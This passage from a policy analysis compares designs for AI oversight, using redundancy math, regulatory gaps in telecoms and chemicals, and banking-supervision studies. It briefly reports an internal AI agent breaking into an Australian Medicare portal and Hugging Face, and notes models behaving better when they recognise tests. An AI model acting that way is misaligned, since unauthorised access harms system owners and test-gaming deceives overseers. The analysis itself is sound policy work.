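Three bodies with p = 0.3 and β = 0.2 miss 6% of dangers through the shared cause and 1.4% through independent failures. The total, 7.4%, is almost three times as high as before. Adding more bodies hardly helps, because even ten would miss 6%. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives engineers the general rule that no amount of redundancy can push the failure rate below the rate of the common cause. Once β is a little above 0.3, the three mediocre bodies are no better than the single strong one.

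Extra examiners also raise more false alarms. If a release needs approval from all three bodies, and each wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, together they block about 27% of safe models. The table compares this rule with some alternatives, assuming independent errors throughout.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One strong body | 10% | 10% |
| One mediocre body | 30% | 10% |
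| Three mediocre bodies, any of which can block | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Three mediocre bodies, two of which must agree to block | 21.6% | 2.8% |

Requiring two of the three to agree catches more dangers and blocks fewer safe models than one mediocre body does, but it misses twice as many dangers as the strong body. Giving all three a veto catches the most dangers but also blocks many safe models. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, replacing one mediocre body with three that can each block a release stops about 62 more safe models for every extra dangerous one. That may be worth it if a dangerous release could start an epidemic, but it is not worth it if the danger is modest and the delays are long.

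### Examiners who rely on each other

Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) criticises the early redundancy theorists for treating agencies like engine parts. People often ease off when they know that someone else is checking, which an engine with a spare doesn't do. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models the problem as a game in which a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to give a task, and each agency chooses its own policy or effort. Several agencies can then do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

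If each of the three mediocre bodies relaxes until it misses half the dangers, and β stays at 0.2, all three miss 10% of dangers through the shared cause and another 6.4% independently. Together they miss 16.4% of dangers, compared with 10% for the strong body alone. Even a rise in each body's miss rate from 30% to about 37% is enough to remove their advantage over the strong body.

Ting finds that redundancy can help when the agencies' aims differ from the principal's, but helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the principal wants. The principal may not need redundancy if it can take the job away from an agency that performs badly.

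If Congress trusted its AI regulator, it would gain little from creating a second one. A second would be worth much more if Congress feared that a future president would tell the first to stand down, provided the president couldn't give the same order to both. State regulators meet that condition better than another federal office would. Gersen adds that capturing several agencies costs an interest group more than capturing one.

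Whether free-riding cancels the benefit of adding monitors depends on how quickly the effort needed for extra vigilance rises. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models a team in which every monitor suffers the same punishment if the system crashes and bears the burden of its own effort. Adding a monitor makes a crash less likely, so all the monitors put in less effort. Cheng's equations imply that if halving a monitor's miss rate always takes the same effort, this drop in effort exactly cancels the benefit of the new monitor, and five monitors let the system crash as often as one. More monitors help if each halving takes more effort than the last.

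AI testing probably belongs to the favourable case, because testers find obvious dangers easily and hidden ones only with great effort. But Cheng's monitors all suffer equally from a crash, while regulators are unlikely to suffer equally from an AI disaster. Officials in a state with no AI companies might expect little blame for a disaster that federal testers also missed, and so have less reason to look hard.

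Every additional body also gives more people access to secrets. After the September 2001 attacks, Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at American nuclear sites could backfire, partly because a larger force is more likely to include someone working with the terrorists. Bunn accepts this in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* but replies that a larger force can also ensure that nobody is ever alone in a position to cause a catastrophe.

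Both points apply to unreleased AI models. If five agencies each had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak a year would be nearly 10%. The agencies could reduce that risk by examining the model together at one secure site instead of each holding a copy, but they would then be more likely to make the same mistakes.

### What AI examiners have in common

Any figure for β in AI oversight is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect a high one. Few competent testers work outside the companies, so separate agencies would tend to hire the same contractors or borrow CAISI's results. Agencies that did their own testing might still run the same public benchmarks and be misled by the same flaws in them.

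Developers also supply much of the evidence. If a company overlooks or hides a danger, every regulator that relies on its safety report will miss it. The model can also cause several regulators to fail at once if it recognises tests and behaves better during them than in ordinary use. Examiners who use AI to design or grade their tests may share that AI's blind spots.

Extra bodies therefore help most when they learn about a company in different ways. A fourth body running the same test adds little, but a confidential line for employees or an investigator reading internal emails could reveal a danger that every test had missed. Gersen describes a way to encourage such differences: Congress can leave it unclear which of several agencies has authority over a subject, then give that authority to the one that develops expertise. This might reward agencies for finding their own methods, though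 it could also make them race to claim jurisdiction.

### The bodies already acting in the United States

California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger firms must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but the law does not let any official hold back a model.

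As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York can punish a company for failing to report or for lying but can't stop a release. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern.

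The three laws provide less redundancy than three independent checks would, because they mostly require the same few companies to send similar information to more officials. An honest mistake in a company's risk assessment would therefore reach all three states. California's protection for employees is the clearest exception, since it gives officials a source that the company doesn't control. Reporting to more states can still help, because one state may act on a report that officials elsewhere chose to ignore.

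State attorneys general can act without an AI law because they enforce general consumer protection laws, which let them demand documents and ask a court to order a company to change its conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when the chatbot had fed users' delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. More than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms are also under way.

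The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power over unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic acknowledged that the investigation might force changes to how it designs its models (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

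The FTC can make a company delete a model, at least through a settlement. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. But the commission can't require a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

These investigators come closer to Landau's redundancy than the state AI laws do, because they collect their own evidence. A lawsuit can uncover an internal email that contradicts a published safety report, even if the model passed every test. But these investigations are slow: the FTC began its inquiry in the summer and was still gathering testimony months later, and a lawsuit can take years. Slow investigation is a reasonable way to deal with a chatbot that harms people one at a time, since officials can correct it while most users are still unharmed. But an attack that kills thousands of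 people in a week would be over before the first hearing. The threat of large damages might make companies more careful beforehand, though it deters less when the damages would exceed everything the company owns.

Because none of these bodies can veto a release in advance, the United States now avoids blocking 27% of safe models. Its system creates confusion and paperwork instead. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms are unsure which AI rules and standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

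### Private overseers in competition

Some proposals would create many private overseers instead of adding public ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise any number of private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

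Ball argues that nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so several approaches should compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A private body could also help companies share safety research, which they might hesitate to do directly for fear of breaking competition law.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. A 2019 version of the proposal used the example of commercial drones whose AI an attacker might trick.

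The main objection to both plans is that companies choose their own overseer and have a reason to choose a lenient one. Overseers then have an incentive to please the companies, as rating agencies before 2008 had an incentive to please the firms that paid them. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to supervise the private regulators. Both remedies require the government to recognise lax oversight before a disaster exposes it, which is hard when disasters are rare and tests are unreliable.

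Competition between overseers also differs from redundancy. Suppose three private bodies miss 10%, 30% and 50% of dangers. If all three examined every model independently, they would together miss 1.5%. In a market where each developer hires only one, a developer looking for an easy certificate would choose the body that misses half. Under ARI's plan, the government would assign a second verifier, which would restore some redundancy and limit the developer's ability to choose a lenient one.

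Ball's tort protection weakens an existing form of oversight. A victim who can't sue a certified developer also can't use a lawsuit to obtain its internal records. However, the protection covers only tort claims over customers' misuse, so attorneys general could still bring cases under consumer protection law.

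## Gaps between regulators, in telecoms and chemicals

Adding regulators helps only if at least one of them examines the danger. Sometimes none does, either because no law assigns the job or because each regulator that could do it leaves it to another. Both are jurisdictional gaps, but they need different fixes.

### How a gap opens

Legislators usually write a regulator's mandate to address a problem of the time, and they define its reach by naming a type of product or firm. They have little choice, since companies need to know whether a law applies to them. Then a technology crosses those categories, as when a telephone company starts selling internet access. Each regulator finds that the technology falls mostly outside its own statute and reasonably assumes that another office is handling it.

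Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) separates two choices Congress makes when it assigns authority by statute. Congress can give a power to one agency or to several, and it can assign all the authority a problem calls for or leave some of it unassigned. The same statute can therefore give one task to two agencies and leave another task without any.

The law professor William Buzbee explains why gaps last even when several bodies could close them. He calls this a regulatory commons, by analogy with a common pasture, where each herder takes too much because the others share the damage. Each potential regulator does too little because the others share the blame. An official who steps in has to put resources into the work, can't control what the other regulators do, and may see their decisions undermine the result, while one who does nothing seldom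 gets blamed for a situation that already existed.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann worked out the arithmetic of such situations in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that n officials could each fix a problem at a cost c to themselves, and that each gains b if anyone fixes it, with b larger than c. A lone official always acts. If several officials can't agree on who should go first and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody acts is:

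(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

When c is 30% of b, nobody acts 9% of the time with two officials, 16% with three and 26% with ten. Real officials can talk to each other, and a lone official whose agency gains less than the work costs won't act either. But the formula gives a reason to think a body with permission to act is worth less than one with a duty to act. If a statute makes one of the ten responsible and punishes it for neglect, the other nine don't make inaction more likely.

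### Telecoms: an exemption that kept moving

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it exempted common carriers, meaning businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve all customers on equal terms. Another agency already supervised them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over supervision of the telephone companies in 1934, and the exemption stayed in the FTC's statute.

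The exemption of common carriers from FTC authority caused trouble once telephone companies sold other things. In October 2014 the FTC sued AT&T Mobility for selling "unlimited" data plans and then slowing the connections of at least 3.5 million customers who used a lot of data. At that time the FCC treated mobile calls, but not mobile data, as common carriage. AT&T argued that the exemption still protected it because it was a common carrier in the rest of its business.

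A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in August 2016. It held that the exemption depended on a company's status, so a firm that was a common carrier in one line of business was exempt from FTC authority in all of them. The FCC could regulate such a firm mainly in its role as a carrier. Verizon had bought the internet company AOL a year earlier, and under the ruling neither agency would have had ordinary consumer-protection authority over much of AOL's business. A technology firm could in principle have avoided FTC oversight by buying a small telephone company.

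The FCC took the FTC's side when the court agreed to rehear the case. In February 2018 the full court reversed the panel and held that the exemption covers only a company's common-carrier activities. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019, eight years after the slowing began.

That ruling narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the FCC decides which activities count as common carriage. Each time the FCC reclassified broadband, the FTC's authority over it changed too, although Congress had not amended the exemption.

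| Decision | Status of broadband | Could the FTC police broadband service? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC orders, 2002 to 2007 | Information service | Yes |
| FCC order of 2015 | Common carriage | No |
| FCC order of 2017, in force from June 2018 | Information service | Yes |
| FCC order of April 2024 | Common carriage, but a court suspended the order before it took effect | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit ruling, January 2025 | Information service | Yes |

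The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 order because it held that the communications statute itself classifies broadband as an information service. A future FCC therefore can't easily change the classification again, which makes the FTC's authority steadier.

Privacy protection suffered most from the instability. In October 2016 the FCC adopted detailed privacy rules for broadband companies, and in April 2017 Congress repealed them. The FTC, the main federal enforcer of privacy promises, could not take over until June 2018, because broadband was still classified as common carriage, which is outside its authority. For those 14 months, the only federal protection for broadband customers' privacy was a general clause in the FCC's statute.

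This gap arose because Congress wrote the exemption to keep two regulators from supervising one firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan have good reasons for attaching AI duties to companies instead of models, but attaching an exemption to companies has the opposite effect, because it exempts everything the company does. The FRONTIER Act contains a milder version of the same risk, because no other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe if the Commerce Secretary declined to.

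### Chemicals: eight bodies and one fertilizer store

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also damaged more than 150 buildings, including a school and a nursing home.

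At least eight public bodies had some role at the plant or in planning for an accident there.

| Body | Its role | Why it missed the explosion risk |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Workers' safety | Its main accident-prevention standard did not list ammonium nitrate, and its last inspection was in 1985 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Plans for accidents with the plant's ammonia gas | Its list left out ammonium nitrate too |
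| Department of Homeland Security | Keeping dangerous chemicals from terrorists | The company never registered |
| Department of Transportation | Moving ammonia by road | Storage lay outside its remit |
| Texas State Chemist | Fertilizer quality and protection against theft | Its rules did not deal with fire |
| Texas environmental commission | Air permits | Explosions lay outside the permits |
| Texas health department | Collecting lists of stored chemicals | It received the figures but did not regulate storage |
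| McLennan County | Local emergency planning | It had no fire code, and neither did the state |

Information about the danger had gone to the wrong office. The company had told the health department that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, about 1,350 times the amount that should have brought it to Homeland Security's attention. The worst accident in the company's plan for the EPA was a ten-minute leak of ammonia gas.

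Ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer, fell outside the main rules because of how the agencies built their lists. In 1990 Congress told both OSHA and the EPA to write rules to prevent major chemical accidents. The EPA listed substances that can drift over a town as a toxic or flammable cloud. Ammonium nitrate is a solid that is stable in ordinary conditions but becomes dangerous when a fire heats it, particularly if it is contaminated or confined. OSHA's list covered some explosive and reactive chemicals but left out ammonium nitrate.

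The agencies still had some authority. The 1990 law also put a general duty of safe operation on anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances, listed or not. OSHA had a separate rule on storing ammonium nitrate, and cited the company under it after the explosion. That rule was in a standard called "Explosives and blasting agents", where a farm supplier was unlikely to look. West therefore had both kinds of gap, because the main accident rules omitted the chemical and the agencies made little use of the broader powers that might have covered it.

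The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, had described the gap in the lists eleven years before. Its 2002 study covered 167 accidents with reactive chemicals, which had killed 108 people since 1980. More than half involved chemicals outside the OSHA and EPA accident rules. The board asked both agencies to extend their rules, but neither did.

The board's final report on West, published in 2016, found that the company had stored the fertilizer in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers. The firefighters had too little training and information to know that they should keep away. The board also found 19 other Texas sites that each stored more than 10,000 pounds of the chemical within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

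In 2015 Texas changed its law to let fire marshals inspect ammonium nitrate stores and to require owners to keep the chemical away from combustible material. Federal progress has been poor. OSHA tried in 2015 to narrow farm suppliers' exemption from its accident rules for ammonia, but a court threw the change out because the agency had skipped the required public consultation. In 2023 Congress let the Homeland Security programme lapse. The EPA revised its accident rules in 2024 but still left ammonium nitrate off the list.

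### AI: the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, though OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patients' records.

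OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours later. They handled it as a report of a software flaw, which they confirmed on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

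Those dates span 92 days. For the first 54, OpenAI had not recorded the break-in. For the next 29, it had recorded the break-in but had not told the Australian government. The last nine passed inside the government. A law requiring developers to report within 72 hours would have shortened only the second period, leaving a total of 66 days. Faster detection inside the company would have saved more time.

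Several rules on incident reporting already existed, and none of them clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia:

- Australian privacy law puts the duty on the organisation that holds personal data, and only when a breach is likely to cause serious harm.
- Australia's critical infrastructure law makes owners report attacks on their own systems.
- Federal agencies are expected to report serious cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. Services Australia told the directorate on 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based partly on the Guardian's reporting.
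- California's SB 53 makes OpenAI report critical safety incidents to state officials. Broadly, though, an AI system that escapes control counts only if it kills or injures someone, or deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

The people who wrote cyber laws expected the criminal to hide and the victim to find the damage. In this case, the intruder's owner kept the logs and knew about the intrusion first, while the victim didn't know about it. Laws that require victims to report don't work in that situation.

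The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks and had not prepared for events of this kind. Officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they weren't sure it was new in kind. Part of the weakness predated the incident. In June 2024 auditors had judged the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

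OpenAI apologises for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators for AI, but The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government has now announced a new regulator with mandatory reporting. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that officials will also study a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

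### Models that never leave the developer

The agent in the Medicare case was not for sale, which put it outside most of the categories that regulators use. Consumer agencies cover dealings with consumers, medical regulators cover devices, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply mainly to models on the European market. A model used only by its developer's own staff fits none of these categories, but it can still affect people outside the company by sending commands to their computers.

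The internal-risk summaries in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly fill this gap. But they rely on the company's own assessment and concern only harm at a very large scale, so they could omit an agent that reads files on a foreign health server.

California encountered this gap before Australia did. SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, also by internal OpenAI models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, calls the narrower scope of SB 53 a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom,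 who had vetoed SB 1047, ordered new safety rules that revive parts of it.

### Do more bodies leave fewer gaps?

The telecoms case supports the claim that parallel bodies reduce gaps. The gap shrank when the courts allowed the FTC authority over more of the business of companies that the FCC also supervises. But the FTC helped because its mandate is defined differently from the FCC's. It polices conduct across most of the economy, so it covers much of what a specialist regulator's definitions leave out.

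West is evidence against the claim. None of the eight bodies carried out an inspection aimed at the danger, and the two with the strongest powers both worked from lists that left out the same chemical. The three state AI laws have a similar weakness, because a harm outside one state's definition of an incident will probably fall outside the others' too.

Supporters of a minimal core can say that a single office at least knows that the job is its own. In Australia a minister who asked why nobody had known in August would have had one regulator to ask. But a core covers only what its short list covers, and most of the American designs would have done little about the Medicare agent:

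- OpenAI's blueprint centres on tests before release, and nobody was releasing this agent.
- Thomas's industry body would test models before internal use, but OpenAI says that the break-in happened during training and evaluation, possibly before any such test was due.
- The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is only for imminent catastrophes, and the Australian prime minister called the privacy effects of this breach minor.
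- ARI's resident examiners would have had the best chance of noticing, because their work includes the company's safety practices as well as its finished models.

None of these plans would clearly have required anyone to tell Canberra.

A new core institution can also widen the gaps between regulators. Once a government has an AI office, the bank and health regulators can easily justify leaving AI problems to it, even problems its statute does not cover. This recreates the commons problem Buzbee describes, with one more regulator involved. Lawmakers can limit this by stating that existing regulators keep their duties and by making one body responsible for problems the others decline.

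Supporters of a narrow mandate can answer that the institution could extend it later, as ARI's regulator could by adding risks to its list. But the chemical rules show that such a power may go unused. The EPA has not added ammonium nitrate to its list, though it has had the authority to do so since 1990 and must by law review the list at least every five years.

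## Conflicting regulators and regulator shopping, in finance

The fertilizer store at West had eight public bodies around it, and none of them inspected for the danger. US banks have the opposite complaint, because several agencies examine them and write rules on the same subjects, and sometimes disagree. A bank can also replace some of its regulators by changing its legal form. This makes regulator shopping possible, in which a firm arranges its affairs so that the most lenient available regulator supervises it. Conflict between regulators mostly hurts the firms, while shopping mostly hurts everyone else, so evidence on one is of little use for judging the other.

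### A measure of fragmentation

In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Journal of Finance, 2025), Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova measure how much US federal agencies regulate the same subjects. They used the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of proposed rules, final rules and notices of things like hearings and enforcement actions. An algorithm sorted its text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, such as endangered species and health insurance, by finding words that tend to appear together.

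For each topic and year, the three economists worked out what share of the words each agency had written. They then squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from one:

fragmentation = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A topic handled by only one agency scores 0. If two agencies split a topic 75/25, the squares of their shares add up to 0.625, so the index is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Three agencies with equal shares give 0.667. Nuclear materials scores about 0.39, close to the 75/25 split, while freedom of information, which concerns every agency, scores 0.95.

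The same algorithm was then used on companies' annual reports to identify which topics matter to each firm. A company that devotes 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.375 and 40% to one scoring 0.667 gets a score of 0.49. Actual scores are much higher, mostly around 0.8. The sample has 60,573 firm-years, each covering one listed company in one year. Banks such as Wells Fargo are among the most exposed firms, because many agencies regulate the few topics they deal with. Hospital chains are among the least exposed. According to LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers* (2023), the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.75 over the period, apart from a jump between 2008 and 2010 during the financial crisis.

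The index is based on word counts and doesn't account for agencies' powers, so an agency that publishes long notices weighs more than one that can close a factory with a single page. It also leaves out the states, so a similar index for AI would miss the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### What fragmentation costs firms

The journal article concludes that fragmentation raises firms' costs, lowers their productivity, profits and growth, and keeps new firms out of an industry. The estimates below come from Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's 2022 draft. Each is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation, which is only 0.027 on the index.

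| Outcome in the following year | Change |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs, relative to assets | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth | About 4 percentage points slower |
| Number of competitors with similar products | 6.1 fewer (the median firm has 26) |

Overhead rose by about one cent per dollar of assets, or $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. The average firm spent about 27 cents per dollar of assets on overhead, so this was an increase of roughly 4%.

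The growth figure is harder to believe, because average sales growth in the sample was about 11% a year and a tiny shift in who writes the rules would have removed more than a third of it. Something else may have changed at the same time, such as a company entering a new business and describing it in its annual report. The economists tested this by dropping every firm whose assets had changed by more than 20% in a year. The effect on sales growth remained but shrank by over 40%. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, which removes the fastest-growing and fastest-shrinking firms.

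Their other checks suggest that there is some real effect. They compared each firm with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year, and they controlled for the amount of regulation. For the published version, they also matched firms to topics at random 1,000 times to test whether chance could produce such results, according to Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's 2026 summary.

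CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, a post by four finance professors, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation makes a firm about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target. The professors argue that companies overseen by several agencies are hard for buyers to value. They also used the 2016 presidential election as a test. After President Trump took office in 2017 and aggregate fragmentation fell, the firms that had been most exposed to it became more likely targets than their peers. The election is an imperfect test because the administration cut regulation in general at the same time, and the 2022 draft shows that fragmentation rose in the oversight of energy conservation and endangered species while it fell in banking.

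### Conflict, duplication and lobbying

Two agencies can burden a firm by making similar or incompatible demands. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of a company that must file two pollution forms. If both forms require the same figures, the company wastes some time. If one agency requires metric units and the other imperial, it wastes more, and in harder cases it may not know which demand to obey.

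Reading 25 years of the Federal Register for contradictions was impractical, so the economists looked at which agencies wrote each document. Agencies that write a document together have presumably settled their differences first. Nearly 80% of documents have only one agency as author. In the 2022 draft, firms that deal mainly with jointly regulated topics suffered less from fragmentation. The effect on overhead was about a fifth smaller, and the effect on return on assets was almost half as large. There was no clear difference in the effects on productivity and sales growth.

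The economists conclude that inconsistency costs firms more than duplication does, but the draft's figures show only that joint drafting removed a fifth of the extra overhead. The remaining four-fifths could come from duplication or from contradictions in the documents that agencies still wrote alone.

Governments can remove some of the cost of overlapping rules without removing a regulator. The AI laws of California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents. A shared form and deadline would save companies some work while both states kept their power to investigate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (2018) distinguishes overlapping rules that are substitutes, which become less effective when regulators use them together, from those that are complements, which work better together. The fragmentation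 index doesn't capture this difference. A rule protecting whistleblowers probably complements a rule requiring safety reports, because an employee can expose a false report. Merging the two into a single filing would remove that check.

The lobbying finding is more relevant to designing an AI regulator. On the draft's figures, firms spent roughly $180,000 less a year on lobbying for each standard deviation increase in the fragmentation of their oversight, probably because a company gets less for its money when no single agency controls the outcome. Gersen's point that capturing several agencies costs more than capturing one leads to the same prediction. But lower spending doesn't prove that firms have less influence. Lobbyists also bring regulators information, and the handful of companies that build frontier AI can easily afford to lobby five agencies.

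Regulators' career incentives contribute to fragmentation. In the published version, the economists found in federal employment data that officials were more likely to win promotion when their agency expanded, especially into subjects outside its core expertise. This seems to contradict Buzbee's regulatory commons, in which officials leave shared problems alone, but both could be true of different subjects. An agency has much to gain from a new field that attracts attention and money, as AI now does, and little to gain from a neglected one such as fertilizer storage.

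This evidence measures what regulation costs firms, not whether fragmented oversight prevents more accidents, frauds or bank failures than concentrated oversight does. The three economists wrote in the draft that companies benefit from having fewer regulators partly because fewer regulators are easier to capture, so some of the savings from merging regulators could come at the public's expense. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) examines tax collection, the goal of another regulator, and links more fragmented oversight to higher effective tax rates. That could mean firms under many agencies avoid less tax, or only that they are too busy to plan their taxes well.

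### One bank, two examiners

Comparing the firms that two regulators supervise isn't enough to show which regulator is stricter. A bank that plans to make risky loans may choose a lenient supervisor, and its later losses would then reflect its plans as well as the supervision. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) studies a part of American banking where this problem is largely absent.

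State-chartered banks answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To spare banks two examinations a year, Congress passed a law in 1994 that led the supervisors to alternate, with a state examination one year and a federal one the next. Small banks are examined every 18 months instead. Because a schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, and the bank has no say, researchers can compare how two regulators treat the same bank under the same rules.

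Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), based on capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The economists had confidential data on these ratings from 1996 to early 2011. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital, which suggests that the examiners had made them admit problems and prepare for losses. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived, apparently because banks expected them to be stricter.

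States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures and more banks close to failing. This doesn't establish that leniency caused the failures. The rotation of state and federal examiners allows a comparison within one bank, but the failure rates were compared between states, and a state in a property slump could have both lenient examiners and failing banks. The economists also tested the common objection that strict supervision reduces new lending, and found no sign that it did.

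### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) wrote to the economists objecting to their draft's opening example, the collapse of Washington Mutual in 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. A federal office, rather than any state, had supervised that bank, and the FDIC had a backup role that its own board policy had restricted. The largest federally supervised banks had also needed public rescues, and according to the letter, their regulators had never classed any of them as a problem bank.

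CSBS made several criticisms of the method:

- State and federal examiners talk throughout, above all when a downgrade is coming, so the examinations are not independent.
- Supervisors can change a rating between examinations, which the draft denied.
- A harsher rating is not necessarily a more accurate one, because weaknesses that one examiner notes may only cause losses by the next visit.
- Banks that alternate with the FDIC make up 86% of the observations, and for those banks the FDIC was more likely than the states to upgrade as well as to downgrade.

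The first point probably strengthens the economists' result, because examiners who confer before they decide should give more similar ratings, and the true difference in strictness would then be larger than the measured one. The point about upgrades is more damaging, because it suggests that FDIC examiners may simply change ratings more often. The letter is also right that frequent downgrades don't show which examiner judged the banks better. The only evidence on that is the link to bank failures, and the rotation doesn't rule out other explanations for that link.

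CSBS was angriest about the draft's suggestion that banks had captured state supervisors. Banks pay examination fees to the states but not to the federal examiners, and the gap between federal and state downgrades was wider for larger banks, as one would expect if state supervisors wanted to keep the banks that paid them most. The economists called this evidence suggestive in the draft, but in the final article, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2014, they found no support for the idea that regulators' self-interest explained the leniency. They attributed it mostly to the weight state examiners gave to local economic conditions, and partly to differences in resources. They kept the finding that federal examiners downgraded banks twice as often as state examiners.

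The important result for AI is that two honest regulators can apply the same rules to the same firm and reach different verdicts. Rotating regulators reveals the difference, and a government could use it to find a lax examiner before a disaster occurs. ARI's plan to rotate private verifiers among AI developers would produce such comparisons, but slowly. Examining five developers once a year would yield 75 examinations in 15 years, while the banking economists had thousands of banks to compare.

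### Banks that chose their supervisor

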